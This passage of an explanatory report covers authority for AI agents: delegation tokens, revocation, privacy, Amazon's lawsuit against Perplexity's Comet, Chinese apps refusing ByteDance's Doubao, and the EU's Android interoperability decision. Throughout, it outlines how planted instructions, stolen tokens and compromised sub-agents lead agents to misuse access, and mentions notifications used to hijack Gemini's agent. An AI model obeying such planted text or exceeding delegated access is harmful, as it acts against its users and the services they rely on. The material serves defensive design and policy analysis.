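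- An attacker induces an agent to misuse its legitimate access.
- A thief copies a token and uses it elsewhere.
- Planted text leads an agent to use permissions outside its task.
- A compromised sub-agent uses access that its part of the job doesn't need.

The researchers first built a system that gave every agent the same broad token and let the model decide which actions to allow. The system had no controls to stop the four attacks, and all of them succeeded.

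Their examination of real software is more informative. They used a script in place of the model to run a scenario in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. They also inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and analysed MCP's authorisation rules. None of the three frameworks supplied any of the eight controls on the researchers' list by default, though developers can add their own. MCP supplied some, such as short-lived tokens, but didn't require authority to narrow when one agent delegates to another.

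Dantuluri and Sundi then compared nine existing standards and tools against the same list. Every control was at least partly available in one or more of them, but no standard combined the following four controls at each handover.

| Control | Effect on the dinner booking | Standards that can fully supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority only narrows | The restaurant's agent can't gain more access than the assistant had | Macaroons, Biscuit |
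| The token works only for its intended holder | Someone who copies the token can't use it | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| The token expires quickly | The restaurant's agent can't use it weeks later | OAuth 2.1, Token Exchange, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE, MCP |
| Software outside the model makes the decision | A planted instruction can't authorise another booking | OAuth 2.1, Macaroons, Biscuit |

Macaroons and Biscuit, two kinds of token whose holders can add restrictions but not remove them, come closest to providing all four controls. They fully provide two and partly provide the other two.

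Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker to show that the four controls can work together. The program, about 160 lines long, issues tokens with all four controls and checks every tool call. It blocked the four attacks, withstood 11 attacks on its own design and rejected 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 with a broad token. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second.

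The 1.5 figure partly reflects the test's design, since it equals the average size of the task each sub-agent received. The researchers also haven't tried the broker with a live model or inside the frameworks they examined. A stolen token still worked if the thief could also present the victim's identity, so the broker is only as secure as the system that verifies identities.

Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code for others to test. They rated the standards based on their own reading, and two of their tables are inconsistent about whether MCP partly supports revocation. Their main finding is still plausible, because McGuinness's draft independently identifies a gap in how standards represent delegation.

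### Restrictions lost between systems

Even a well-designed token does not protect the user if a restriction is lost before it reaches the service. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The agent's policy correctly records the recipient and the content, but the system then converts the policy into a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks the token correctly and would still let the agent send anything to Bob.

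Zhou and Zhang require that the combined systems permit nothing beyond what the user delegated. To check this, someone must translate technical operations into the terms the user approved, for example by identifying which web request completes a purchase. The translation can go out of date. A tool might start forwarding data to an outside company without the user's approval, even though its name and permissions haven't changed.

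Several agents can also together exceed a limit that each one obeys. Suppose the dinner assistant asks two restaurants' agents to look for a table and gives each a token for one reservation. If both agents book a table, the user ends up with two. Zhou and Zhang recommend a shared record in which an agent claims the single permitted booking before making it. The software must check the record and enter the claim in one indivisible step, or both agents could claim the booking at the same moment.

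### Restricting an agent in the middle of a task

Revoking all of an agent's access also ends its useful work. On 19 October 2026, Microsoft announced controls that can reduce access instead, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026). Each agent receives only the permissions its approved task needs and can't have authority its user lacks. While the agent works, the system continually assesses risk from the agent's activity, settings and accessible resources.

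If the risk rises, the system can stop the agent from changing data but let it keep reading it. It can also limit the data available, restrict network connections or require a person's approval. At the highest risk levels, it can isolate the agent or shut it down. For example, if an agent that processes expenses reads a planted instruction and attempts something unrelated, the system could withdraw its permission to approve expenses but let it continue reviewing them.

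The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* reports that a company can contain a risky agent without locking out the employee who uses it. This depends on the agent having its own identity. If the agent used the employee's login, the same restriction would also keep the employee from tasks such as approving expenses.

Blocking changes protects the company's records but not its secrets, so a company worried about theft would also need to restrict the agent's network connection. The controls also act only after the system detects signs of trouble, and a harmful payment could go through before then. Irreversible actions therefore still need fixed limits.

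Microsoft also plans to have AI "Guardian Agents" investigate changes in risk and recommend or apply restrictions under policies that people set. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026) explains that security staff would struggle to review every alert in a company with thousands or hundreds of thousands of agents. But planted text could mislead a guardian agent, as it could any automated reviewer, so the agent needs narrow permissions of its own.

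### Actions under way and copies already taken

Suppose the user calls off the dinner on Friday afternoon and revokes the assistant's access. Zhou and Zhang point out that what revocation can prevent depends on how far each action has progressed.

| Situation when the user revokes access | What revocation can do |
|---|---|
| The assistant hasn't read a guest's latest reply | Block it from reading the reply |
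| An email is waiting to go out | Stop it, if the software checks permission again before sending |
| The assistant has submitted the deposit payment | Nothing by itself; the payment service would have to cancel the request |
| The assistant has saved the guests' replies | Nothing to the saved copy, unless other software controls its use |
| The restaurant has received the guests' names | Nothing; the restaurant already has them |

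Revoking a token should also revoke any tokens derived from it. Otherwise, if the restaurant's agent holds a token derived from the assistant's, it could keep acting after the assistant has lost access. The issuing server therefore has to track which tokens derive from which, and each service has to check for revocations. A service that checks only a token's signature will accept a revoked token until it expires, so short lifetimes are a useful backup.

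Automatically cancelling every later token can cause problems when several people share an agent. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that withdraws one person's delegation but keeps the agent's access if it still has independent permission from someone else.

Sometimes it is unclear whether an action went through. If the connection fails just after an AI assistant submits a restaurant deposit, revoking the assistant's access prevents another attempt, but someone still has to check with the payment service to find out whether the restaurant received the money.

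If the user still wants the dinner, the assistant needs a safe way to try again. In Vuppala's design, an identical retry returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. This is less reliable if the assistant changes its plan after a failure, because the service could treat a request for a table at 7:45 instead of 7:30 as a new booking.

Chan and colleagues propose rollback systems that can void or undo an agent's actions. Such a system could cancel the second table booking, but the restaurant would still know about a guest's allergy. Microsoft advises companies to rehearse shutting down an agent and reversing its common mistakes before an emergency.

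### The privacy cost of identifying every agent

Giving every agent an identity also makes its user easier to track. South and colleagues warn that a company providing logins, such as Google or Facebook, could follow an agent's activity across many services. A personal assistant's activity might reveal where its user eats, banks and sees a doctor. The audit logs that help investigators reconstruct a mistake contain similar details, often about other people too.

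An agent could use a different identifier with each service so that the services couldn't easily match their records, although the login company might still be able to. Verifiable credentials, which are signed digital statements, can offer more privacy. An agent booking a table could use one to prove that a real person had authorised the booking, without revealing the person's name or contacting a central login company. However, South and colleagues note that existing login systems have well-tested ways to revoke access, while revocation for verifiable credentials would need more work to operate at scale. A user may therefore have to choose between more privacy and an easier way to withdraw an agent's access.

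Chan and colleagues add that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and endanger people's safety. Attackers could also use leaked logs to learn which agents are worth targeting and which websites those agents visit, then plant instructions there. As a safeguard, a trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity and reveal it only when necessary, such as for legal action. Chan and colleagues leave open who could request the identity and under what conditions.

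They also accept that some uses of agents may not justify identifying the user. A restaurant has reason to want someone accountable for a missed booking, but it doesn't need to know who is asking about its opening hours.

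## When a service may refuse an agent

When an agent identifies itself, a service can refuse it. A booking site that recognised the dinner assistant could turn it away, even though one of the site's customers had sent it. US banks already refuse agents through their account terms. The dispute is over whether an agent needs only the customer's permission or the service's as well. In 2026 this dispute reached a US appeals court, in a case between Amazon and the AI search company Perplexity, and set much of China's app industry against ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

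### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. The law firm WSGR describes how the Assistant works, based on the court's opinion. If a user asks it to find a set of dinner plates on Amazon, the browser loads Amazon's page as usual. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the page. The Assistant then carries out those instructions in the browser. Perplexity's servers direct the steps but never connect to Amazon's servers, so the requests Amazon receives come from the user's computer.

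Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store, according to National Law Review. Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string that would have shown when the agent was active and let Amazon block it. Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to evade it within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* of 31 October 2025, Amazon told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and to identify its agents openly.

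Amazon sued four days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It also complained that Comet sent private account data to Perplexity's servers, according to Mondaq (2026). Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reported Amazon's position that apps that buy things for people should respect a business's decision on whether to take part. Perplexity accused Amazon of "bullying" and said Comet stored customers' login details locally.

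An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), supported Amazon's position. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that a platform could revoke an outside company's access even if users had willingly shared their passwords with that company. According to Mondaq, a company that kept accessing the platform after receiving a cease-and-desist letter violated the CFAA.

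In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Amazon Wins US Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots*. On this view, an agent needs permission from both the user and the service. She ordered Perplexity to stay out of password-protected parts of the store and destroy its copies of Amazon's data, but the order never took effect because the courts suspended it during Perplexity's appeal.

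### Who "accessed" Amazon

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. To win under the CFAA, Amazon would have to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation or beyond its authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in damage. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes their conclusion that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers".

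The judges took "access" to mean entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity's servers had not entered Amazon's, because only the user's browser communicated with Amazon's servers. Perplexity had not used the Assistant to enter them either, because it was the user who employed the Assistant. The Assistant itself couldn't be the intruder, because the CFAA applies to people and organisations, and the court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The case also differed from *Power Ventures* because the user gained access through their own computer.

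Amazon objected that Perplexity's servers actively directed the Assistant inside protected parts of the store. The objection is reasonable, since a user who asks for dinner plates doesn't choose each click. The court replied that receiving screenshots and returning instructions did not by themselves amount to entry. But it left open whether other evidence could show that Perplexity had enough control over the Assistant to count as entering.

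The court was also concerned about Amazon's customers, because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits. If Perplexity had entered illegally, people who used Comet could have faced charges for helping it. Courts generally resolve ambiguities in criminal laws in favour of the accused, and the judges did so here. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had also argued in a brief that Amazon's interpretation would discourage journalists and researchers from using automated tools to study websites, according to the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026).

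On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep Comet out and left the August ruling in place. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the statement in the opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

### What the court did not decide

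The ruling means only that, on the evidence so far, Amazon probably can't use these two computer-crime laws to stop Comet. It doesn't give customers a right to send agents wherever they like. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes a footnote in which the court said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as interfering with someone's property.

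Relying on terms of service could leave customers worse off. If an agent's visit to Amazon counts as the user's, the user may also be the one breaking Amazon's rules. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, worries that people could accidentally take on serious legal risk if they had to check every website's terms before using an agent. But he also asks why the law shouldn't support a company that has clearly said it doesn't want agents. Website operators need the power to keep out attackers, but he expects them to claim more of it than they need.

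On 20 September, Amazon invoked its terms against another agent, Meta's Muse, and began blocking it after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions they had accepted. The August ruling does not stop Amazon from blocking agents by technical means, so a customer can be free of liability under the CFAA and still be unable to use the agent.

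The ruling also doesn't settle how the law treats agents that run on their developers' servers. Comet's defence depended on the user's browser making the connection, whereas ChatGPT Agent contacts the website from a data centre. National Law Review expects that courts might treat such agents differently, along with agents that act without a specific instruction or whose developers control the login details. Two versions of the dinner assistant could make the same booking for the same user, but only the one in the user's browser would clearly resemble Comet. This distinction is odd from the restaurant's point of view, because both versions would affect its booking system in the same way.

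Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court with statements that server evidence contradicted. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that at a hearing on 20 November the judge thought at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that by 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the amended case but allowed claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to continue. No court has yet finally decided whether Perplexity broke the law.

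### How Chinese apps refused Doubao

In China, apps have mostly settled whether they may refuse agents by simply blocking them. In December 2025, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153, an early model with the Doubao assistant built into its system. Doubao automates the screen, so it can work in other companies' apps without their cooperation. Within days, the shopping app Taobao and the messaging app WeChat were closing unexpectedly on the phone, according to 聯合新聞網's *不願讓AI操作 豆包手機遭逾百款App拒絕*. Kenh14's *Chiếc điện thoại phơi bày hệ sinh thái phức tạp* adds that banking apps refused transactions until users turned Doubao off.

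Some of these blocks may have been automatic. Fraud controls check for unusual behaviour, and software that taps through an app doesn't scroll and pause as the account's owner would. A WeChat representative said the company had taken no specific action and that Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, might have triggered existing security controls. ByteDance still withdrew Doubao from WeChat and financial apps after users reported errors and suspended accounts, according to Chip.pl's *Firma stojąca za TikTokiem celuje w nową branżę i wywołuje ogromne poruszenie* (2025).

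ByteDance tried again on 14 September 2026 with a consumer version of its Doubao assistant and a set of rules called the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP). Under SAEP, an app's developer can block Doubao entirely or only on particular pages or for particular actions. A restaurant app could, for example, let Doubao search for tables but not cancel bookings or read saved addresses. Developers apply by form or email, and ByteDance promises to respond within three working days. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) reports that ByteDance updates its public list of refusals every Wednesday.

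For the first 30 days, until 14 October, Doubao would in principle operate only apps whose developers had explicitly agreed. 萬 explains in *字節豆包手機推AI自動操作App 微信、淘寶等155款應用拒接入* that from then on, Doubao could gradually start operating any app whose developer hadn't refused, depending on the app's level of risk. Developers can still refuse later.

Many of China's biggest apps refused. Yicai Global counted 151 in mid-October, 65 of them connected to Tencent, which owns WeChat. Other reports counted 155, including 66 from Tencent's group and 23 from Alibaba's, which includes Taobao. Together, the two groups made up 57% of that list. The others included banks, the three largest telecom operators and rival AI apps such as DeepSeek and Kimi. By 21 October the total had reached 166, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *豆包手機助手主動限制AI對金融類應用的操作能力*.

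That day, Doubao also announced that it was restricting its own use of banking, trust, payment, online finance and credit apps. The restriction covers the whole category, so a small lender benefits even if it doesn't know about SAEP. Lianhe Zaobao cites industry concerns about exposed login codes, mistaken transfers and unclear liability.

A refusal can also affect the phone's owner. On 24 September, people with the new NaviX Ultra phone reported that the Tencent game Honor of Kings had warned them about their device and logged them out. Doubao said it hadn't performed any operations on Tencent's game systems, and nobody has confirmed the cause. If Tencent's security controls did respond to the phone itself, they kept out people who were playing the game by hand.

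### Access by default or by agreement

Perplexity, Doubao and Amazon have followed different rules about consent. Perplexity treated the user's permission as sufficient even after Amazon had objected. Doubao now enters an app unless its developer objects. Amazon's statement about Muse would require agents to respect a refusal, but it doesn't make clear what they should do when a business has said nothing.

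| Rule | The service has refused | The service has agreed | The service has not replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's permission is enough | The agent may enter | The agent may enter | The agent may enter |
| Access unless the service objects | The agent stays out | The agent may enter | The agent may enter |
| Access only if the service agrees | The agent stays out | The agent may enter | The agent stays out |

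The two rules that respect a refusal differ only when a service has neither agreed nor refused, but that could be most cases. Suppose there are 1,000 restaurant booking sites that the dinner assistant might use, of which 60 have refused agents, 40 have agreed and 900 have never considered it. The assistant could use 940 sites if silence counted as agreement, but only 40 if it counted as refusal. Most of the 900 restaurants would probably welcome the booking, and few would have time to negotiate an agreement with each agent's developer.

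Silence may also mean that a service doesn't know an agent is using it. Tencent has lawyers who follow ByteDance's announcements, but a small clinic with a booking app may not. SAEP covers only Doubao, so if 20 companies adopted similar protocols, the clinic would have to send 20 refusals to keep all their agents out. A single refusal that all agents could read would make this default much fairer.

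Requiring a service's agreement before an agent can use it protects services whose operators aren't paying attention, but it favours large AI companies that can negotiate. The Chinese AI company StepFun has signed agreements with nearly 100 businesses, including the payment app Alipay and the travel site Ctrip, so that its STEPX Neo agent can use their programming interfaces. World Journal's *中國AI代理熱 引爆平台生態戰* describes the agent's main uses as ticketing, travel and local services, which carry relatively little risk. A new company with no partners would start with an agent that could do almost nothing.

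Whether an agent should need a service's permission in advance depends on what the agent could do by mistake. An agent can reasonably book a table unless the restaurant objects, but a hospital should have to agree before an agent uses its records system. Doubao's policy already makes a similar distinction, although ByteDance decides which apps count as risky.

Either default also depends on agents identifying themselves, and few developers will voluntarily build agents that do so if the likely result is a complete ban. But a service that can't tell agents from customers may block both.

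### Security and market position

Amazon has security reasons to be wary. It told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, which go into secure storage. Comet faces a privacy complaint, filed on 27 November. According to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*, two users allege that Comet sent Perplexity the full address of each page they visited, even after they switched off its access to their browsing history. No court has ruled on the claim, but a store has reason to care what happens to its customers' data after an agent reads its pages.

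Amazon also has a commercial reason to refuse agents. It earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, and shops and brands pay for those ads so that people will see them. Perplexity argued that this was Amazon's real concern, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs", according to Marketing Brew's *What the Perplexity-Amazon lawsuit could mean for digital advertising* (2026). Amazon denied this and said its reputation would suffer if customers missed cheaper products, faster delivery and its recommendations.

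That reply concerns the quality of shopping rather than security, and it is a weak reason to overrule a customer who prefers the agent. Someone who finds that Comet misses bargains can stop using it. Amazon has its own AI shopping tool, Rufus, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said he expects to work with outside agents over time. This suggests Amazon objects less to agents in general than to those it hasn't approved.

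The companies behind the Chinese apps have similarly mixed motives. An agent that compares products for the user takes over some of the influence that Taobao sells to merchants through search rankings and advertisements. 萬 points out that merchants might then move their advertising budgets to the agent's developer, and ByteDance already competes with these companies in advertising and online shopping. Its Doubao app reached 77.2% of China's AI app users in August 2026, according to 최 in *'14억의 AI비서' 中 더우바오 금융 앱 제한, 계좌 사고 우려에 제동*. Open access could therefore weaken Tencent and Alibaba while letting another large company see what people do in their apps.

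Tencent and Alibaba are also building agents. In June, WeChat began letting developers give AI access to the small programs they run inside its app, and phone makers such as Honor can call some WeChat functions with permission. Alipay refused Doubao but works with StepFun. These arrangements fit both explanations for the refusals, because a programming interface gives the app's owner more control over an agent than screen automation does and also lets the owner choose its competitors.

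Banks and telecom operators depend less on advertising, so they are better evidence that security matters in its own right. Their customers could lose money or control of a phone number. A shopping app has a weaker case for refusing agents entirely. SAEP would let Taobao allow product searches but block orders and account changes, which would prevent the most damaging mistakes. But Taobao would still have to trust ByteDance to follow those settings and not to misuse what Doubao saw on the screen, so its refusal isn't necessarily a pretext.

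How a service treats its own and its partners' agents is a more useful test of a refusal than its stated motive. If Amazon requires every agent to identify itself, protect login details and ask before paying, and admits any that comply, the rules serve security even if they also protect its business. If it bans an outside agent that meets the same standards as its own agent, Rufus, security doesn't explain the ban. Amazon can currently ban such agents through its terms and technical blocks, whereas the EU has ordered Google to open parts of its system to rival assistants.

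## When the law makes a platform admit rival assistants

The company that makes a phone's operating system can limit what an assistant does in every app, whereas a shop can block an agent only from its own site. That company usually has an assistant of its own. On Android phones, Google's Gemini can read the screen, wake at a spoken phrase and operate other apps in the background, while an assistant that the user installs mostly can't. A small company's assistant for arranging dinners would therefore start at a disadvantage, even if it did the job well.

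The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to gatekeepers, large platforms that the European Commission has designated because they stand between businesses and their customers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free and effective access to the same hardware and software features that its own services use.

The European Commission designated Android in 2023, and on 16 July 2026 it adopted a decision setting out what Google must do for rival AI assistants on Android. The Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that the decision is legally binding but doesn't assess whether Google has broken the law, so it carries no fine. The Commission can open a separate case if Google fails to comply. Fines under the DMA can reach 10% of a company's annual global revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals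 EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*.

The economist Fiona Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, argues for acting early. Most people carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on it can't reach them any other way. Google spent tens of billions of dollars a year on agreements that made its search engine the default on phones and browsers. Regulators in Europe and the United States then tried for more than a decade to undo the resulting monopoly, with little success. Scott Morton expects the same to happen with assistants if only Gemini can use Android's most important features. She is predicting where the market is heading, and accepts that Gemini currently faces strong competitors, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

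### The 11 features

The decision covers 11 Android features, which the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sorts into four groups. Google may limit five of these features to assistants that have passed a security certification.

| Group | Feature | What a rival assistant can do with it | Certification allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button | Open over the current screen and use what is on it | No |
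| Invocation | Always-on wake word | Respond to a spoken phrase, even with the display off | No |
| Context | Central store of app data | Search data that apps have chosen to share | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Offer suggestions without being asked | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Actions | Structured integration | Carry out tasks that apps have made available, such as sending a message | Yes |
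| Actions | Screen automation | Operate apps in a separate window while the user does something else | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change settings and control media | Yes |
| Resources | Android's on-device models | Use the AI models already on the phone | No |
| Resources | Other on-device models | Run its own models on the same terms as Google's | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working when the user isn't looking at it | No |

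Google must provide these features in Android 18, the next major version, and by 1 August 2027. It has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. Access must be free and work on other manufacturers' Android phones too. If Google adds a function to one of the features, it must give rivals that function at the same time as its own services.

Google also can't reserve the features for the user's default assistant. Until now, for example, only the default assistant could search the central store of app data, and Android allows one default at a time. Scott Morton points out that a rival could not use the store while Gemini was the default.

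The new access would be more than enough to arrange the dinner. According to The Hacker News, structured integration with Google's own apps must let a certified assistant retrieve and draft Gmail messages, manage calendar events, read and write text messages, and place phone calls. The assistant could then call a restaurant that doesn't take online bookings. If the restaurant had an app without structured functions, the assistant could use screen automation instead.

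### Certification and the ways around it

Google will run the certification scheme, called the Qualified AI Assistant Programme. It can assess assistants itself, but it must accept certificates from independent certifiers it has approved. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when applications open. Each assessment must take no more than four weeks, so an assistant submitted on the first day could have a decision about two months before the August deadline.

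The decision limits what a certifier may test. An assistant may have to show that it checks with the user before a sensitive or irreversible action, avoids disclosing data by accident and meets basic standards for app security. It may also have to show that it withstands attacks, such as malicious input, that would override the user's wishes. Google needs the Commission's agreement to add anything else, and Gemini must meet the same conditions.

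Some of these conditions are hard to measure. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, notes that a regulator can't check whether an assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" the way it could check a permission scope. An assistant must also have advanced reasoning abilities that let it act autonomously on the user's intentions. This is an odd requirement for a security scheme because it could exclude a simple, predictable assistant. Services other than AI assistants can apply through a separate process.

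After certification, Google can suspend an assistant only if it has consistent evidence of practices that can cause severe and immediate harm to users. It must give this evidence to the Commission and the certifiers, and the developer must get an answer to any appeal within a month. Wolters Kluwer objects that the decision doesn't explain how strong the evidence must be. Google's automated systems for disabling harmful apps have wrongly flagged legitimate ones, and a small company could lose many of its users if its assistant went a month without its main functions.

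The two published analyses differ on whether Google can permanently withdraw a certificate. According to The Hacker News, the decision prevents Google from revoking a certificate issued by an independent certifier, though Google could drop the certifier. According to Wolters Kluwer, the decision puts Google in charge of revoking certificates as well.

Google must let users waive the certification requirement for a particular assistant on a particular device, and it can't hide the option in the developer settings. This stops Google from using certification to shut out a competitor that people want. But a developer whose assistant failed the security test could ask users to waive the requirement during setup, and, as with Muse, people might agree without realising what they were allowing. Their protection would then depend on how clearly Google's waiver screen explains the risk.

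App developers have less control than users. They decide which tasks to offer through structured integration and which data to put in the central store, but an assistant doesn't need their agreement to operate their apps through the screen. However, the decision requires that an app be able to hide sensitive views, such as a bank's page showing account numbers, from an assistant controlling it.

Google may also let developers block automation in parts of an app or keep an app's contents out of an assistant's suggestions, but it doesn't have to. ByteDance's rules for Doubao in China let an app refuse the assistant entirely. Android developers aren't guaranteed that option, which Signal has asked operating systems to provide.

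### What changed after the April draft

Google won several of these limits during the consultation. The Commission published draft measures in April 2026 and invited comments until 13 May. Its final decision is considerably more cautious than the draft.

| Subject | April draft | July decision |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting of assistants | Only by neutral third parties, and only in Google's app store | Google may require certification for five features and may carry it out itself |
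| Deadline for most features | 1 January 2027 | 1 August 2027 |
| Several wake words at once | 1 January 2027 | 1 August 2028 |
| Google's progress reports | Public versions of all reports | A public version of the final report on each feature; others only at the Commission's request |
| Technical method | Often a particular programming interface | More often a result that Google must achieve |

The draft listed 13 features and the final list has 11, but little has disappeared. In its explanation, the Commission now treats access to Google's apps as part of structured integration and unprompted suggestions as part of context-aware intelligence.

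Wolters Kluwer argues that the changes give Google back much of the control the draft had removed. The five features that may require certification are nearly the same ones that matter most to a competitor. Without a certificate or a waiver, a rival assistant could hear the user ask for a restaurant table but couldn't use Android's new tools to book it. The less specific technical requirements will also make violations harder to spot. Outside developers can test whether a named programming interface works as documented, but they may struggle to prove that Google has failed to deliver an equally good result by other means.

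That flexibility could also improve security, since Google can choose a safer design if it gives rivals the same result. The loss of public reports is harder to defend, because assistant developers are the most likely to notice a problem and will now see less of Google's progress before the deadline.

### Google's objection

According to The Hacker News, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, objected that the decision gives outside apps "sensitive and powerful device permissions" and so puts phone security at risk. He argued that manufacturers currently vet assistants and that the decision removes this safeguard. Google also maintains that Android is already open, according to Anews' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* (2026).

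For five of the features, Walker's complaint about vetting fits the April draft better than the final text, which added certification. The complaint is stronger for ambient data, because any app can request continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen without a certificate, and Google can't limit requests to certain kinds of app. Google may still require technical protections such as encryption. It can also ask the Commission to require certification for ambient data too, if it can show good cause.

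The Commission relies mainly on users to decide which assistants to install and which features each one may use. EU data protection law and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, still apply. Google can add its own safeguards if they are strictly necessary and proportionate. It must keep objective evidence that they are needed, allow someone else to verify them and apply them equally to its own services.

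User consent is the weakest part of this answer. It doesn't cover the people whose messages appear on the screen, and the decision could make it easier for users to consent without much thought. Google's own services can use the phone's sensors with fewer prompts and privacy indicators than outside apps, which have to request permission each time. Rivals must now get the same treatment as Google, so they will be able to show fewer prompts unless Google makes Gemini show more.

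The requirement to treat Gemini and its rivals equally is a better answer, because Gemini has the same weaknesses. Notifications are among the data that rivals will receive, and SafeBreach used them to hijack Gemini's Android agent. Refusing access to everyone except Google would not have prevented that attack. Still, each additional assistant is another possible target, so Google is right that opening these features adds risk even if every rival is as careful as Google.

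### The challenge in court

On 28 September 2026, Google asked the EU's General Court to annul all or part of the Android decision, in a case that Digital Policy Alert lists as T-639/26. It also challenged a separate order to share search data with competitors. Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, said the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android".

Google has asked the court to suspend an order while the case continues, but its spokesperson linked the request to the search data, according to CNA's *Google asks EU court to suspend order*. Shared search histories are hard to take back, whereas rivals don't get access to Android until 2027. The Android deadlines therefore still apply, and Google has to prepare for them even though it might later win the case.

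The law firm Macfarlanes expects Google to argue that outside assistants could expose phones to malware and leaks, and that the order would hold back innovation. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reported no ruling by 2 November. If Google wins, other gatekeepers would find it easier to resist such detailed instructions.

### Apple's missing assistant

Apple announced its new assistant, Siri AI, on 8 June 2026 but said it would not release it on iPhones or iPads in the EU because of the same law (*Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, 2026). Europeans can use it on Macs. Google, by contrast, had launched Gemini's Android features before dealing with the regulators.

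According to Apple, the Commission's reading of the DMA would give any AI system "nearly unlimited access to a user's device". Apple proposed a Trusted System Agent, an intermediary that would let rival assistants safely use the same features as Siri AI. It also offered to release Siri AI immediately and introduce the intermediary over 18 months. The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* reports that the Commission rejected both proposals.

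The Commission gives a different account. It said Apple was "unable to develop interoperability solutions that meet essential EU privacy and security standards", according to MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access*. The Commission also said Apple had asked for a blanket exemption. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the decision to withhold Siri AI was "Apple's and Apple's only", and that nothing in the DMA stopped the company from launching new products, according to Newsday.

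The two accounts may partly describe the same offer. Apple could see an 18-month introduction as a reasonable transition, while the Commission could see it as an exemption, because Siri AI could have gained many users before its rivals had full access. An intermediary is sensible in itself because, as with Progent and MiniScope, it could let Apple enforce limits that don't depend on each assistant's good behaviour. The intermediary would be easier to reconcile with Article 6(7) if Siri AI had to use it too.

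Apple also opposed the draft measures for Android. In its response to the consultation, Apple (2026) warned that wake words could lead to accidental or unauthorised recording, and that the requirements on data and app actions would create further privacy and security risks. Apple has a commercial interest in the outcome, since the Commission could make similar demands for the iPhone.

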